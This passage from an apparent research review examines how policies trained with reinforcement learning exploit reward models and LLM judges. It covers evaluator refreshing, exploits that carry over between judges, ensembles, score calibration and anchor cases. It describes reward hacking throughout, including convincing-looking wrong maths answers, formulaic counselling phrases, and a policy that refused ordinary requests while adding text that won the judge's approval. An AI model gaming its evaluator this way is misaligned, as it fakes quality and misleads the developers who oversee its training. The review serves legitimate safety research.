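The roleplay result is convincing because EvoRS beat the untrained policy by 4.4 to 5.2 points under each of the three judges. The writing result is weak, since EvoRS won 502 of 994 comparisons with the fixed rubrics for each prompt and lost 463. Under GPT-5.6, its writing scored only 0.2 points higher than the untrained policy's.

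Frequent updating was not enough. The two methods that changed only the criteria left the policy worse at roleplay than before training. When Li and colleagues restricted EvoRS to changing criteria, its roleplay score fell to 61.2, which supports their view that the scoring method must also change.

Another run used EvoRS's final scoring system, unchanged, from the start. Roleplay quality was 60.6, no better than before training. If the benefit had come from finding one good evaluator, this run should have matched the original. The result suggests that even an evaluator already corrected for many exploits needs further changes once a policy trains against it, although several runs would make the evidence stronger. Changing the evaluator also slows training. An average step in the writing runs took 802 seconds with EvoRS and 511 with the single fixed rubric.

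### Dynalize: adding penalties to a fixed reward model

Baldo and colleagues leave the reward model alone and correct its score:

training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties the answer triggers

If one answer scores 2.0 but triggers two penalties, its reward is 1.0, and a clean answer that scores 1.2 beats it.

They tested the method on a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps. The reward model for counselling had learned from the choices of clinical psychologists, and the one for short stories from readers' preferences. Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 prompts, with each answer marked as above or below average for its prompt. It looks for faults in the above-average answers because training is making those more common. A fault becomes a new penalty only if it has examples from at least two prompts and no existing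 penalty covers it. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list of penalties. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

Without penalties, exploits spread widely. About 60% of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits also appeared in the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model does not score. More than 90% of the final counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 faults that GLM 5.2 had listed in the other run. The average reply showed more than four of them, compared with fewer than two when penalties were used.

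The next table gives scores on two outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories. The late scores are averages over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

| | Counselling, best (1–6) | Counselling, late | Stories, best (0–100) | Stories, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

In both tasks the reward model gave higher scores to the policy trained without penalties, which the benchmarks rated worse. The penalties delayed and reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it, since both benchmark scores still slipped from their peaks.

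About half of the late gain in counselling comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic language. That score rose by 1.14 points, while clinical accuracy rose by 0.19. Many of the penalties target formulaic language, so the counselling probably improved less than the overall score suggests.

Some penalties also set GLM 5.2's judgment against that of the psychologists. One penalizes replies that hedge an observation with phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark", and another penalizes replies that reassure the patient that an exercise won't be a burden. GLM 5.2 classed both as faults because the reward model seemed to be encouraging them. The policy may well have overused them, but a psychologist might consider some of them good practice, and Baldo and colleagues don't report asking one.

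The reward model never changes, so it keeps giving high scores to an exploit after the penalty is removed. In the story run, the system introduced a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and had to reintroduce it at step 45.

Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the counselling reward model. They paired highly scored replies that triggered no penalty with replies to the same prompts that triggered at least one, and added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 comparisons. Retraining barely changed the reward model's test accuracy, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against the retrained model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, and the faults that GLM 5.2 found were mostly new. Training on multi-turn conversations did not prevent the decline either. Retraining once on known exploits seems to leave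 many others, at least with this reward model.

### Whether policy and evaluator can go wrong together

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, an April 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, objects to this whole approach because a policy and an evaluator that change together may settle on a subtler error that they share. In the formula above, the evaluator would then agree with its source of corrections, and all the remaining error would lie in the source.

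The evaluator's scores would not rise to implausible levels, and the reviewing model would identify no errors, so a developer could mistake the absence of the usual warning signs for success. With a fixed evaluator, a reviewing model can at least detect when its judgments begin to differ from the evaluator's.

The nearest thing to a demonstration comes from a video generator that Su and colleagues first trained against a fixed reward model. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of movement in the videos fell from 68 to 28. They then refitted the reward model continually on real videos and the generator's newest output. Movement first rose to 84 or 90, depending on the learning rate, but had fallen to 17 and 19 by steps 450 and 750, respectively. The average of six quality measures fell from 81 before training to 72 and 73. Scores for consistency between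 frames improved because frames differ less when there is little movement.

According to Su and colleagues, the refitted reward model could hardly tell generated videos from real ones and scored both at about 0.55. The generator's target was 0.9, so training kept pushing the generator towards a score it couldn't reach. Their full method, CORE, replaces the fixed target with the score of a real video for the same prompt and adds a term that keeps generated videos close to real ones. They report that CORE averaged 84 after 600 steps, but the paper's list of all its runs gives about 81 for both CORE runs, so CORE may only have preserved the original quality.

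This failure shows that updating an evaluator doesn't keep it reliable. The failure was easy to detect, though, with ordinary measures of movement. Video generators may also be more prone to this kind of failure than language models, because the reward model's gradients pass directly into the generator.

The papers on the language experiments report no similar collapse, but whether those experiments could detect a shared error depends on what was used for the final marking. Cooper used answer keys both to guide the updates and to mark the tests, so the tests would miss bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer. This matters less if the developer only wants correct answers.

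One of the three judges used for EvoRS belongs to the same GPT family as the model that designed the changes, but the other two also preferred the EvoRS roleplay. EvoRS also reduced repetition, which was measured by a simple count rather than a model's judgment. Repeated five-word sequences made up 12% of the text with EvoRS, 23% before training and 31% with fixed rubrics for each prompt.

Li and colleagues also used people for two small checks. In one, human labels for exploits agreed with a Qwen model's labels on 90% of 60 outputs. In the other, on writing preferences, people ranked 20 groups of answers and agreed with the combined ranking of three language models on 71% of pairs. Across 480 groups, those models agreed with one another on 84% of pairs. The lower agreement with people could come from a bias the language models share or from ordinary differences in human taste.

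Dynalize's evaluation is the least independent. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients in the counselling benchmark and judged both benchmarks. Baldo and colleagues had two other models judge the same counselling conversations, and the late advantage was 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. The counselling result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of GLM 5.2's judging. The other models did not judge the stories, and no psychologist rated the counselling.

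The results are evidence against errors peculiar to one judge, but not against errors that many language models share. The runs were also short, at 120 steps for EvoRS and 200 for Dynalize, and a subtle drift might take longer to appear. A direct test would have people rate answers from several points in a long run without knowing which evaluator was used in training. It would be evidence of joint drift if the gap between their ratings and the model judges' ratings widened during training, and widened more with an updated evaluator than with a fixed one.

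### What laboratories disclose

Universities did most of this work, and no developer of a leading commercial model took part. The papers therefore can't show how often OpenAI, Anthropic or Google change an evaluator during production training, what prompts a change or who approves it.

Dynalize comes closest to commercial practice. It comes mainly from the health company Sword Health, which used its own counselling data and reward model, but the paper reports an experiment and does not describe how the company trains its products. The EvoRS comparison includes a rubric that gains criteria during training, an approach that comes from DR Tulu, a 2025 project that trained a model to write research reports. Li and colleagues say that in their version, a model adds criteria after seeing the policy's current answers, and the system discards criteria that no longer separate good answers from bad.

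Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of large general-purpose models, gives an unusually clear account of updating an evaluator in its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2. The company keeps training a critic, a model that compares the policy's answers, on the policy's newest answers to problems with checkable solutions. It hopes this will also improve the critic's judgement of open-ended answers. The method resembles Cooper's use of answer keys but extends it to tasks that have none. The report does not compare this critic with a fixed one, so outsiders can't tell how much the updating contributed.

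## Whether exploits carry over when the evaluator is swapped

A developer can swap an evaluator for a different one instead of correcting it. The swap limits overoptimisation only if the new evaluator does not share the old one's errors. Otherwise, the new evaluator also rewards the exploits that the policy has already learned.

Carry-over puts a number on this:

carry-over = wrong answers that both evaluators accept ÷ wrong answers that the old evaluator accepts

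Suppose there are 100 kinds of wrong answer. Judge A accepts 20 of them, and the policy has learned to write all 20. Judge B also accepts 20. If only four kinds are accepted by both judges, the carry-over is 20%, and replacing A with B ends the reward for 16 of the policy's exploits. If both accept 16 of the same kinds, the carry-over is 80%, and the swap ends the reward for only four.

Chance alone would produce a carry-over of 20% here, because B accepts 20% of all wrong answers. At that rate, B also accepts 16 kinds of wrong answer that the policy has not learned yet. How long the swap helps depends on how quickly the policy learns them.

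### Exploits learned against Qwen judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured both whether exploits carry over between judges and how fast judge hacking happens. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems, in 12 pairings with judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each judge was given the problem and the policy's solution, but not the reference answer. The reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was correct. Using several judges with the same policy, and several policies with the same judge, helps separate the effect of the judge from the effect of how much stronger it is than the policy.

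Wang's measure corrects for how lenient a judge was to begin with:

fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted now − share accepted at the start) ÷ (1 − share accepted at the start)

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as before, 1 if it accepts all of them, and negative if it accepts them less often. In the invented example, judge B's fooled fraction for A's exploits would be 0 if 20% of them carried over and 0.75 if 80% did.

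After 100 to 150 steps, the fooled fraction of the judges used in training ranged from 0.37 to 0.99, while the policies' accuracy on new problems rose by at most four percentage points in any pairing. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less, although 12 pairings were too few to rule out the gap between judge and policy as the cause. With the same small policy, judges of similar size had very different fooled fractions, at 0.37 for a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters, 0.67 for a Llama judge with 8 billion and 0.85 for an OLMo judge with 7 billion.

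Wang then showed a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers learned against the two larger Qwen judges partly fooled it, with fractions from 0.07 to 0.36. Answers learned against the smallest Qwen judge hardly worked, at 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. Some of the higher figures are inflated because the automatic marking counted some correct answers as wrong. In a check of 50 answers marked wrong from one pairing with the largest Qwen judge, 12 were correct.

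A possible explanation is that a weak judge rewards obvious mistakes that no other judge would accept, while a strong judge rewards only more convincing ones. Wang's count of error types gives this little support, since simple arithmetic errors were about equally common under all three Qwen judges. If the pattern holds, swapping helps most when a developer replaces a weak judge, though starting with the stronger judge might have been better.

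Low carry-over also gave no lasting protection. When Wang trained the same policies directly against the Llama judge, the judge's fooled fraction passed 0.3 after about 19 steps with the smaller policy and 34 with the larger one, and later settled near 0.8 with both. A policy already trained against another judge might learn to fool Llama faster or slower than these, which had just finished fine-tuning. A KL penalty, which Wang did not use, would have slowed them. Still, the figures suggest that a swap between judges of this size could stop working within tens of steps.

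### Mistakes that look right to several families

The carry-over was larger in an earlier study that Wang builds on. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote answers to maths problems, judged them itself, and trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the answers to other judges that were not used in training. The last column of the table applies Wang's formula to Zhou's figures.

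| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion (used in training) | 65% | 91% | 0.73 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 59% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 57% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% | 0.65 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 48% | 57% | 0.17 |

The raw percentages exaggerate the carry-over to a lenient judge such as Gemma, which accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers before any training. Even after the correction, the exploits worked on Gemma more often than on either of the larger Qwen judges, so choosing a successor from another developer does not ensure that its errors will differ. The figure for Llama falls in the middle of Wang's range, so partial carry-over from Qwen to Llama is fairly well established for maths problems of this kind.

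Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer can only assess how plausible a solution looks, and different judges find similar solutions plausible, so training moves the policy towards mistakes that look right to all of them. After training, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter and neatly laid out, with faulty arithmetic. Judges from all three families newly accepted the wrong answers to 255 questions, and for 117 of these, none of the three had accepted the policy's earlier answer. Training therefore produced new shared errors and made old ones more common.

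Exploits also carried over in the other direction, from Gemma to Qwen. Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model as both policy and judge. Three of five runs ended with a badly fooled judge, and Zhou showed the answers from two of them to a Qwen judge. The share of wrong answers the Qwen judge accepted rose from 35% to 62% in one run and 64% in the other. In a run where the Gemma judge had not been fooled, the Qwen judge's acceptance rate stayed flat.

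Zhou deliberately weakened the policy in these experiments by having it reply in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept it wrong about four times in five. When the policy could reason at length and solved most problems, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true accuracy by only nine points, compared with 74 in the short format. This gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so shared errors do the most harm on tasks that the policy usually fails.

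### Agreement is a poor guide to shared errors

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a developer choosing a successor can't always rely on comparing how two evaluators score ordinary answers and avoiding a pair that agree too closely. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a large OpenAI model, as the gold evaluator and trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these had also learned from the gold evaluator's written reasoning.

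All the judges became exploitable, but the exploits carried over in only some cases:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold evaluator on ordinary answers (100 is perfect) | Did its exploits also fool the gold evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, scores immediately | 87.8 | No |
| 4 billion, reasons, learned from scores only | 85.1 | No |
| 4 billion, reasons, learned from the gold evaluator's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |

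The judge whose exploits carried over agreed with the gold evaluator slightly less than the largest judge did. Unlike the other judges, it had learned the gold evaluator's way of reasoning, and apparently the weaknesses that came with it. It was a Qwen model imitating an OpenAI model, so a developer could not have spotted the connection from the model family either. The developer would need to know whose judgments each evaluator had learned from.

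A person could easily recognize the shared exploit. The policy refused ordinary requests and added text that persuaded the evaluator to approve of the refusal. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold evaluator's instructions several times to warn against this, but the exploit still worked. This suggests that refreshing an evaluator's prompt can be much less effective than it sounds.

The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard, a popular public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, and a different scoring method. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons against the benchmark's reference model, placing it above several much larger commercial models. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. A developer who swapped in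 GPT-4.1 to check either policy would have seen high scores and might have taken them as confirmation.

GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the transfer between them does not show that the exploit would fool an unrelated developer's model. The transfer also depended on the policy, as two other policies trained against the same kind of judge scored much lower on the benchmark.

### What a policy keeps from the old judge

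Some effects of the old judge can outlast the swap even if the new judge would never have caused them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what policies learn from a judge's mistakes. In 814 training runs, policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered trivia questions or said they didn't know. They earned 1 point for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for saying they didn't know.

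When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the policy mostly memorised that answer for that one question. Judges rewarded their own policies' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only three points more often on new questions, so about 9% of the effect remained. When errors shared by the judges were included, 26% remained. Habits of style, such as length, carried over to new questions much more. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs that tested this.

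The effect of wrongly rejecting answers could also spread to other questions. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that a Llama policy gave about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, the policy refused to name 98% of the other former capitals it had known, although none of those questions had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it named 94% of them correctly. To confirm the cause, they used a fairly lenient grader and set only the verdicts on the 12 training answers by hand. The policy refused to name 5% of the other former capitals when all 12 verdicts were favourable and 90% when all were unfavourable.

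A swap might not reverse this, because a new judge can reward a correct answer only if the policy produces one. Yue and Vance compared judges built on models from four developers, though they did not test a successor. When one strict judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Replacing any of these judges with another would probably have left the policy with the same blind spot.

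The losses were severe only when the judges were strict. At the judges' ordinary thresholds, the Llama policy lost at most 12% of the former capitals, but the judges also accepted many more wrong answers. Two evaluators with better information did not have this trade-off. Policies trained against the much stronger Claude Sonnet, or against a judge that could read the reference answer, refused none of the capitals they knew.

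### Predicting which exploits a successor will reward

A developer can estimate part of the carry-over before training resumes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 crude exploits, short outputs that contain no solution but that some judges mark as correct. They predicted which one a policy would adopt from its exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that use the exploit × share of those that the judge accepts

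With 256 answers per step, an exploit that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. In the 12 main runs where a policy came to exploit its judge, the first exploit to take hold always had the highest exposure. It also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs.

Only 19 of about 175,000 answers from the original policy contained any of these exploits, so Lyu and colleagues added them to the policy's fine-tuning data. A policy that has already trained against a vulnerable judge would not need this addition. If it used an exploit in 80% of its answers and the successor accepted 5% of those, the exploit would still be rewarded about ten times per step. No exploit with an exposure below 1.9 took hold in the main runs.

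The exploit could still disappear after the swap. As in Cooper, training favours answers that score above the average for their problem. If the new evaluator accepts 5% of the exploits and 30% of the policy's honest attempts, the exploit should become rarer. But a policy that no longer makes honest attempts may have too little variety left to recover, like the continued policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

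These crude exploits carried over very unevenly. One judge accepted two of them on 63% and 61% of problems, while the model it was built from accepted them on 13% and 37%. A third judge accepted none of the 14 on more than 0.4% of problems. Testing a candidate successor on a list of known exploits takes little effort, and in this case it would have clearly favored the third judge.

Such a test provides little evidence about exploits not on the list. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit with a fixed rule and repeated four of the runs, the policy found a different exploit each time. The plausible mistakes in Zhou's experiments would be even harder to list because they share no wording.

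### One evaluator after another, or several at once

If two evaluators have different errors, a developer can use both at once, as an ensemble, instead of swapping them. In 2023 Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models helped reduce overoptimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues reported in *Helping or Herding?* that they did not eliminate it. Wolf and colleagues' average over reward models from successive rounds is also an ensemble.

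In the example with judges A and B, suppose an answer earns a reward only if both accept it. Four kinds of wrong answer then get through at 20% carry-over and 16 at 80%, compared with 20 under either judge alone. If the developer instead swaps A for B, 20 kinds get through both before and after the change. If the developer keeps alternating, an exploit that fools only A loses its reward whenever B is in use, but one that fools both is always rewarded. Alternation should therefore favour the shared exploits over time, and these are the same ones that get through when both judges must accept.

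On this reasoning, an ensemble protects better but takes more compute. An ensemble that requires every judge to accept an answer also rejects more good work. If three judges each accept 90% of correct answers and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only 73% of them.

Newer results show how much shared errors weaken an ensemble. Zhou combined a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge and accepted an answer only if all three judges did. This panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers from the main run, and 65% on average over three runs. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have accepted 47% in the main run.

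A simple model helps explain the result. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look convincing and half look clumsy, and each judge accepts 80% of the convincing ones and 10% of the clumsy ones, or 45% overall. Three such judges would all accept the same wrong answer 26% of the time, compared with about 9% if their errors were independent, because the convincing half tends to fool all of them. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, all three accept 51%. Adding judges of the same kind lowers the share that all of them accept, but each judge still gets easier to fool as the policy learns to make its answers look more convincing.

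Training directly against the panel did not solve the problem. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a fourth judge, not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%. The policy had learned errors general enough to get past the fourth judge too, which is a serious problem for a developer who was holding that judge in reserve as a successor.

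Yue and Vance found similar results for wrongly rejected answers. A majority vote of five judges separated right answers from wrong ones better than the individual judges did. But when Yue and Vance made the vote as strict as the single judges, it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers about former states, and the two policies they trained with it refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

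Changing how a judge reaches its verdict worked much better in Zhou's experiments than adding or replacing models. A Qwen judge told to recheck the solution accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2%. Zhou also used a version of this method as the training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

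This method is close to having the judge write its own answer key, and it has the same limits. The judge must be able to solve the problem, and the task must have a final answer to compare, so the method offers no obvious way to judge a story or a counselling session. When Zhou applied it to programming problems, it helped the larger judges but made the smallest one easier to fool.

### Rotating judges on a schedule

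None of these experiments replaced one judge with another during a run. Zhou and Wang gave finished answers to new judges, which shows how a new judge would score the policy at the time of the swap, but not whether the policy would then unlearn its exploits, find new ones or return to the old ones when the first judge came back.

Researchers could test rotation directly by training several copies of the same policy for the same number of steps on problems with an answer key that no judge sees. One group would use judge A throughout, another would use judge B, a third would alternate between them every 20 steps, and a fourth would need the approval of both. To show that rotation helps, the alternating group would have to finish with more correct answers than both single-judge groups, because beating only the group with the worse judge could be the result of spending half the time with the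 better one. Researchers would also need to vary the interval, because Wang's policies fooled some judges in fewer than 20 steps and took well over 100 to fool others to the same degree.

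## What a refresh discards, and how often to refresh

A refresh can disrupt a training run even if it removes every exploit and makes the evaluator more accurate, because developers build other parts of the run around the evaluator they have. They learn which of its scores to distrust, choose cut-offs that suit its scale, balance its reward against the KL penalty, and compare its scores from month to month.

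### What survives and what does not

The ability to tell better answers from worse ones seems to survive a refresh fairly well. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each training pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer. On maths problems, training on newer answers made judges up to 7.6 percentage points more accurate on such answers, with little loss of accuracy on older ones. The judges only had to pick the better of two answers, so the test could not detect a change in the scale of their scores.

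Knowledge of an evaluator's error patterns is easier to lose. Corrections such as Dynalize's penalties target the faults of one reward model, and its successor may have different ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave LLM judges sound research proposals along with authoritative-sounding criticism taken from other proposals. The misplaced criticism lowered one Qwen judge's scores by 0.95 points and its successor's by only 0.30. A correction designed for the old judge's weakness would therefore overcorrect the new judge's scores.

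Thresholds also depend on the scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single score from a Bradley–Terry reward model is not the probability that an answer is good. Developers who use scores for tasks such as blocking unsafe answers therefore have to calibrate them first, and recalibrate for each new reward model.

The KL penalty may need retuning as well. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the new reward model doubles a one-point lead between two answers. Training then raises the relative frequency of the higher-scoring answer by a factor of about 55 (e⁴) instead of about seven (e²), unless the developer also doubles λ. Wolf and colleagues used the same penalty weight in all four rounds, so their experiment can't show whether retuning would have helped.

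### Why equally accurate reward models give different scores

Suppose a second reward model adds a constant c to the first one's score for every answer to a prompt, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

[r(A) + c] − [r(B) + c] = r(A) − r(B)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only this difference, so both models predict the same preferences and fit the annotators' choices equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition. The table gives an invented example.

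| Answer | First reward model | Constant added | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 2.0 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 1.0 | −1 | 0.0 |
| Prompt 2, answer C | 0.5 | +3 | 3.5 |
| Prompt 2, answer D | −0.5 | +3 | 2.5 |

Both models give A a 73% chance of beating B, and C a 73% chance of beating D. But a developer who keeps every answer scoring above 0.8 would keep A and B under the first model and A, C and D under the second. The average score also rises from 0.75 to 1.75 although no answer has changed, so a chart of average scores would wrongly suggest that the answers had improved.

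These constants need not affect training. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies the answers' weights by the same factor, which cancels out when the weights are normalized. The constants cause harm when a developer compares scores across prompts or evaluators.

Stretching the scores, by contrast, changes the predicted preferences. Doubling every score in the first column would raise A's predicted chance of beating B to 88%. A model with doubled scores would still pick the same winners as the original, so both would do equally well on a test that counts only correct choices, even though they need different KL penalties.

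### Standardising the scores

A simple remedy is to have each evaluator score the same reference answers and then convert its scores:

standardised score = (score − mean on the reference answers) ÷ standard deviation on the reference answers

This aligns the overall level and spread. The developer can instead leave the scores alone and multiply λ by the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old one, which has a similar effect on the KL balance. The reference answers must stay the same, because standardising each month's scores on that month's outputs would always make the average zero and hide any improvement or decline.

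Normalizing with one mean and one standard deviation can't remove constants that differ between prompts. In the example, C would still rank below A under the first model and above it under the second. Subtracting each prompt's own mean would make both models score A and C at +0.5 and B and D at −0.5. But A would then tie with C even if people thought A was much better.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much this loss matters. They took 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and had six reward models each pick the best 30% of answers across all prompts. With the original scores, the selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on 12 separately generated answers to the same prompt. The ratings of the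 selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The differences in average score between prompts therefore carried useful information, although Bradley–Terry training does not require them to.

Developers can supply that information deliberately by using human ratings on an absolute scale. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models to match the average rating of each prompt's answers as well as the differences between those ratings. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average rating of the selected answers by 0.12 points, although accuracy within prompts was 75.3% instead of 76.1%. A developer who chose between these two models by pairwise accuracy would have picked the worse one for selecting data.

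### Anchor cases with human labels

Standardising can make two evaluators agree even when both are wrong. A developer can check each evaluator against the same human standard by using anchor cases, a fixed set of human-labelled outputs that every evaluator scores.

The most detailed evidence comes from marking school essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. Each model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the models' average scores differed by up to 219 points. All five version changes in the study shifted the average score, with effects ranging from a 133-point fall to a 125-point rise. A school that made the switch behind the 133-point fall could have mistaken it for a decline in its pupils' writing. Adjusting each version on 100 anchor essays removed almost all of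 that false decline, leaving a typical error of about seven points.

Anchors were less successful at correcting individual decisions. At a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheaper models wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, meaning that the human score was a pass. Sunkavalli then shifted the model's scores by its average error on 100 anchors. This reduced wrong fails to 10% of the essays but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so the model still misclassified 26%. A constant adjustment cannot correct a judge that is too harsh on some essays and too generous on others.

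More anchors helped only a little. The typical error, averaged over the models, fell from 191 points without anchors to 167 with ten and 160 with a hundred. Some of the remaining error may come from the human scores, because each essay had only one score and no record of who gave it. The study is a single-author preprint, and none of its judges supplied a training reward.

Old anchors also become less representative as a policy's answers change during training. A developer can keep the original set for comparisons over time and add newly labelled outputs to check the evaluator on the policy's current answers.

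### A period in which both evaluators score the same outputs

If the developer keeps using the old evaluator for a while alongside the new one, it can compare their scores output by output. Zhang and Yang did this for three pairs of judges, comparing average scores and selections on a pool of 220 or 300 machine-learning research proposals. They used separate anchor proposals to measure how well each judge distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones.

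| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score, in standard deviations | +0.33 | −0.11 | +0.45 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Gap between sound and flawed proposals, old judge | 1.88 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Gap between sound and flawed proposals, new judge | 3.17 | 3.92 | 0.24 |

The change in Gemma's average score was tiny and not statistically significant, but more than a third of its top choices changed. Some top choices change even when the same judge scores everything twice, because its answers are partly random, but changing the version added between 12 and 35 percentage points to this turnover. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments still addressed the details of each proposal, so a developer who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem.

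The overlap shows where two evaluators disagree but not which is right. The new Gemma judge separated sound from flawed proposals much better than the old one, so many of the changes in its top choices may have been improvements. The difference between the judges was clear only because the anchors came with information about their quality.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls on anchors before switching judges. If the new judge gives the same score more than half the time, or barely separates good from bad, the developer should not use it. If it reorders the anchors more than repeated scoring would, the developer should rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, adjusting the scale is enough.

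They settled the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, then applied them unchanged to a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The test indicated that the scale should be adjusted. On a larger set of proposals, the adjustment reduced disagreement about which ones passed the cut-off from 33% to 19%. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, even a linear adjustment fitted on the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in disagreement between individual proposals.

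In a training run, an overlap could also help find exploits, since answers that the old evaluator scores highly and the new one scores poorly are good candidates for human review. The comparison would miss answers that both overrate, and scoring everything twice takes more compute. Zhang and Yang's judges scored finished proposals, so their results don't show how the change would affect a policy.

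### An evaluator kept out of training

A developer can also keep one evaluator out of the reward and use it only to score the policy. Its scores then form a continuous series, however often the training evaluator changes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, show why this adds something to a test on anchors, because checking only a judge's accuracy can lead a developer to choose the less useful reward. They trained small policies on medical and scientific questions and graded the results with gpt-oss-120b, which took no part in training. When the training judge was the smaller gpt-oss-20b, asking it for ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts made it less accurate on fixed answers in all four settings. Yet the policies trained on its ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produce fewer ties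 and so give the policies more differences between answers to learn from.

However, the larger and smaller gpt-oss models come from the same family, so the grader may have shared some of the judge's errors. In Zhou's experiment with a panel of judges, the policy learned to fool even a fourth judge that had never been part of the reward. A held-out evaluator also becomes less independent each time the developer uses it to choose between training runs, because the chosen run may be the one that best exploits the evaluator's errors. Humans still need to check a sample of its scores.

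### A simple model of the refresh interval

These remedies reduce how much a refresh discards but don't eliminate the loss, so refreshing constantly would be wasteful. The following model and its numbers are invented for this report to illustrate the trade-off.

Suppose exploits reduce quality by an extra a points each period, and the developer refreshes the evaluator every T periods. Each refresh causes start-up error S, measured as the total quality lost while the developer recalibrates. A share q of the accumulated exploitation loss remains after each refresh.

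After many refreshes, every interval looks the same. Let L be the loss just after a refresh. It grows to L + aT before the next one, and the share q of that is again L:

L = q(L + aT), so L = qaT ÷ (1 − q)

The loss rises in a straight line, so its average over the interval is L + aT/2. Adding the start-up cost per period gives

average loss = aT(1 + q) ÷ (2(1 − q)) + S/T

Longer intervals increase the first term and reduce the second. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best interval and the loss that goes with it:

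best T = √(2S(1 − q) ÷ (a(1 + q)))

lowest average loss = √(2aS(1 + q) ÷ (1 − q))

With a = 0.5 and S = 9, the results are as follows.

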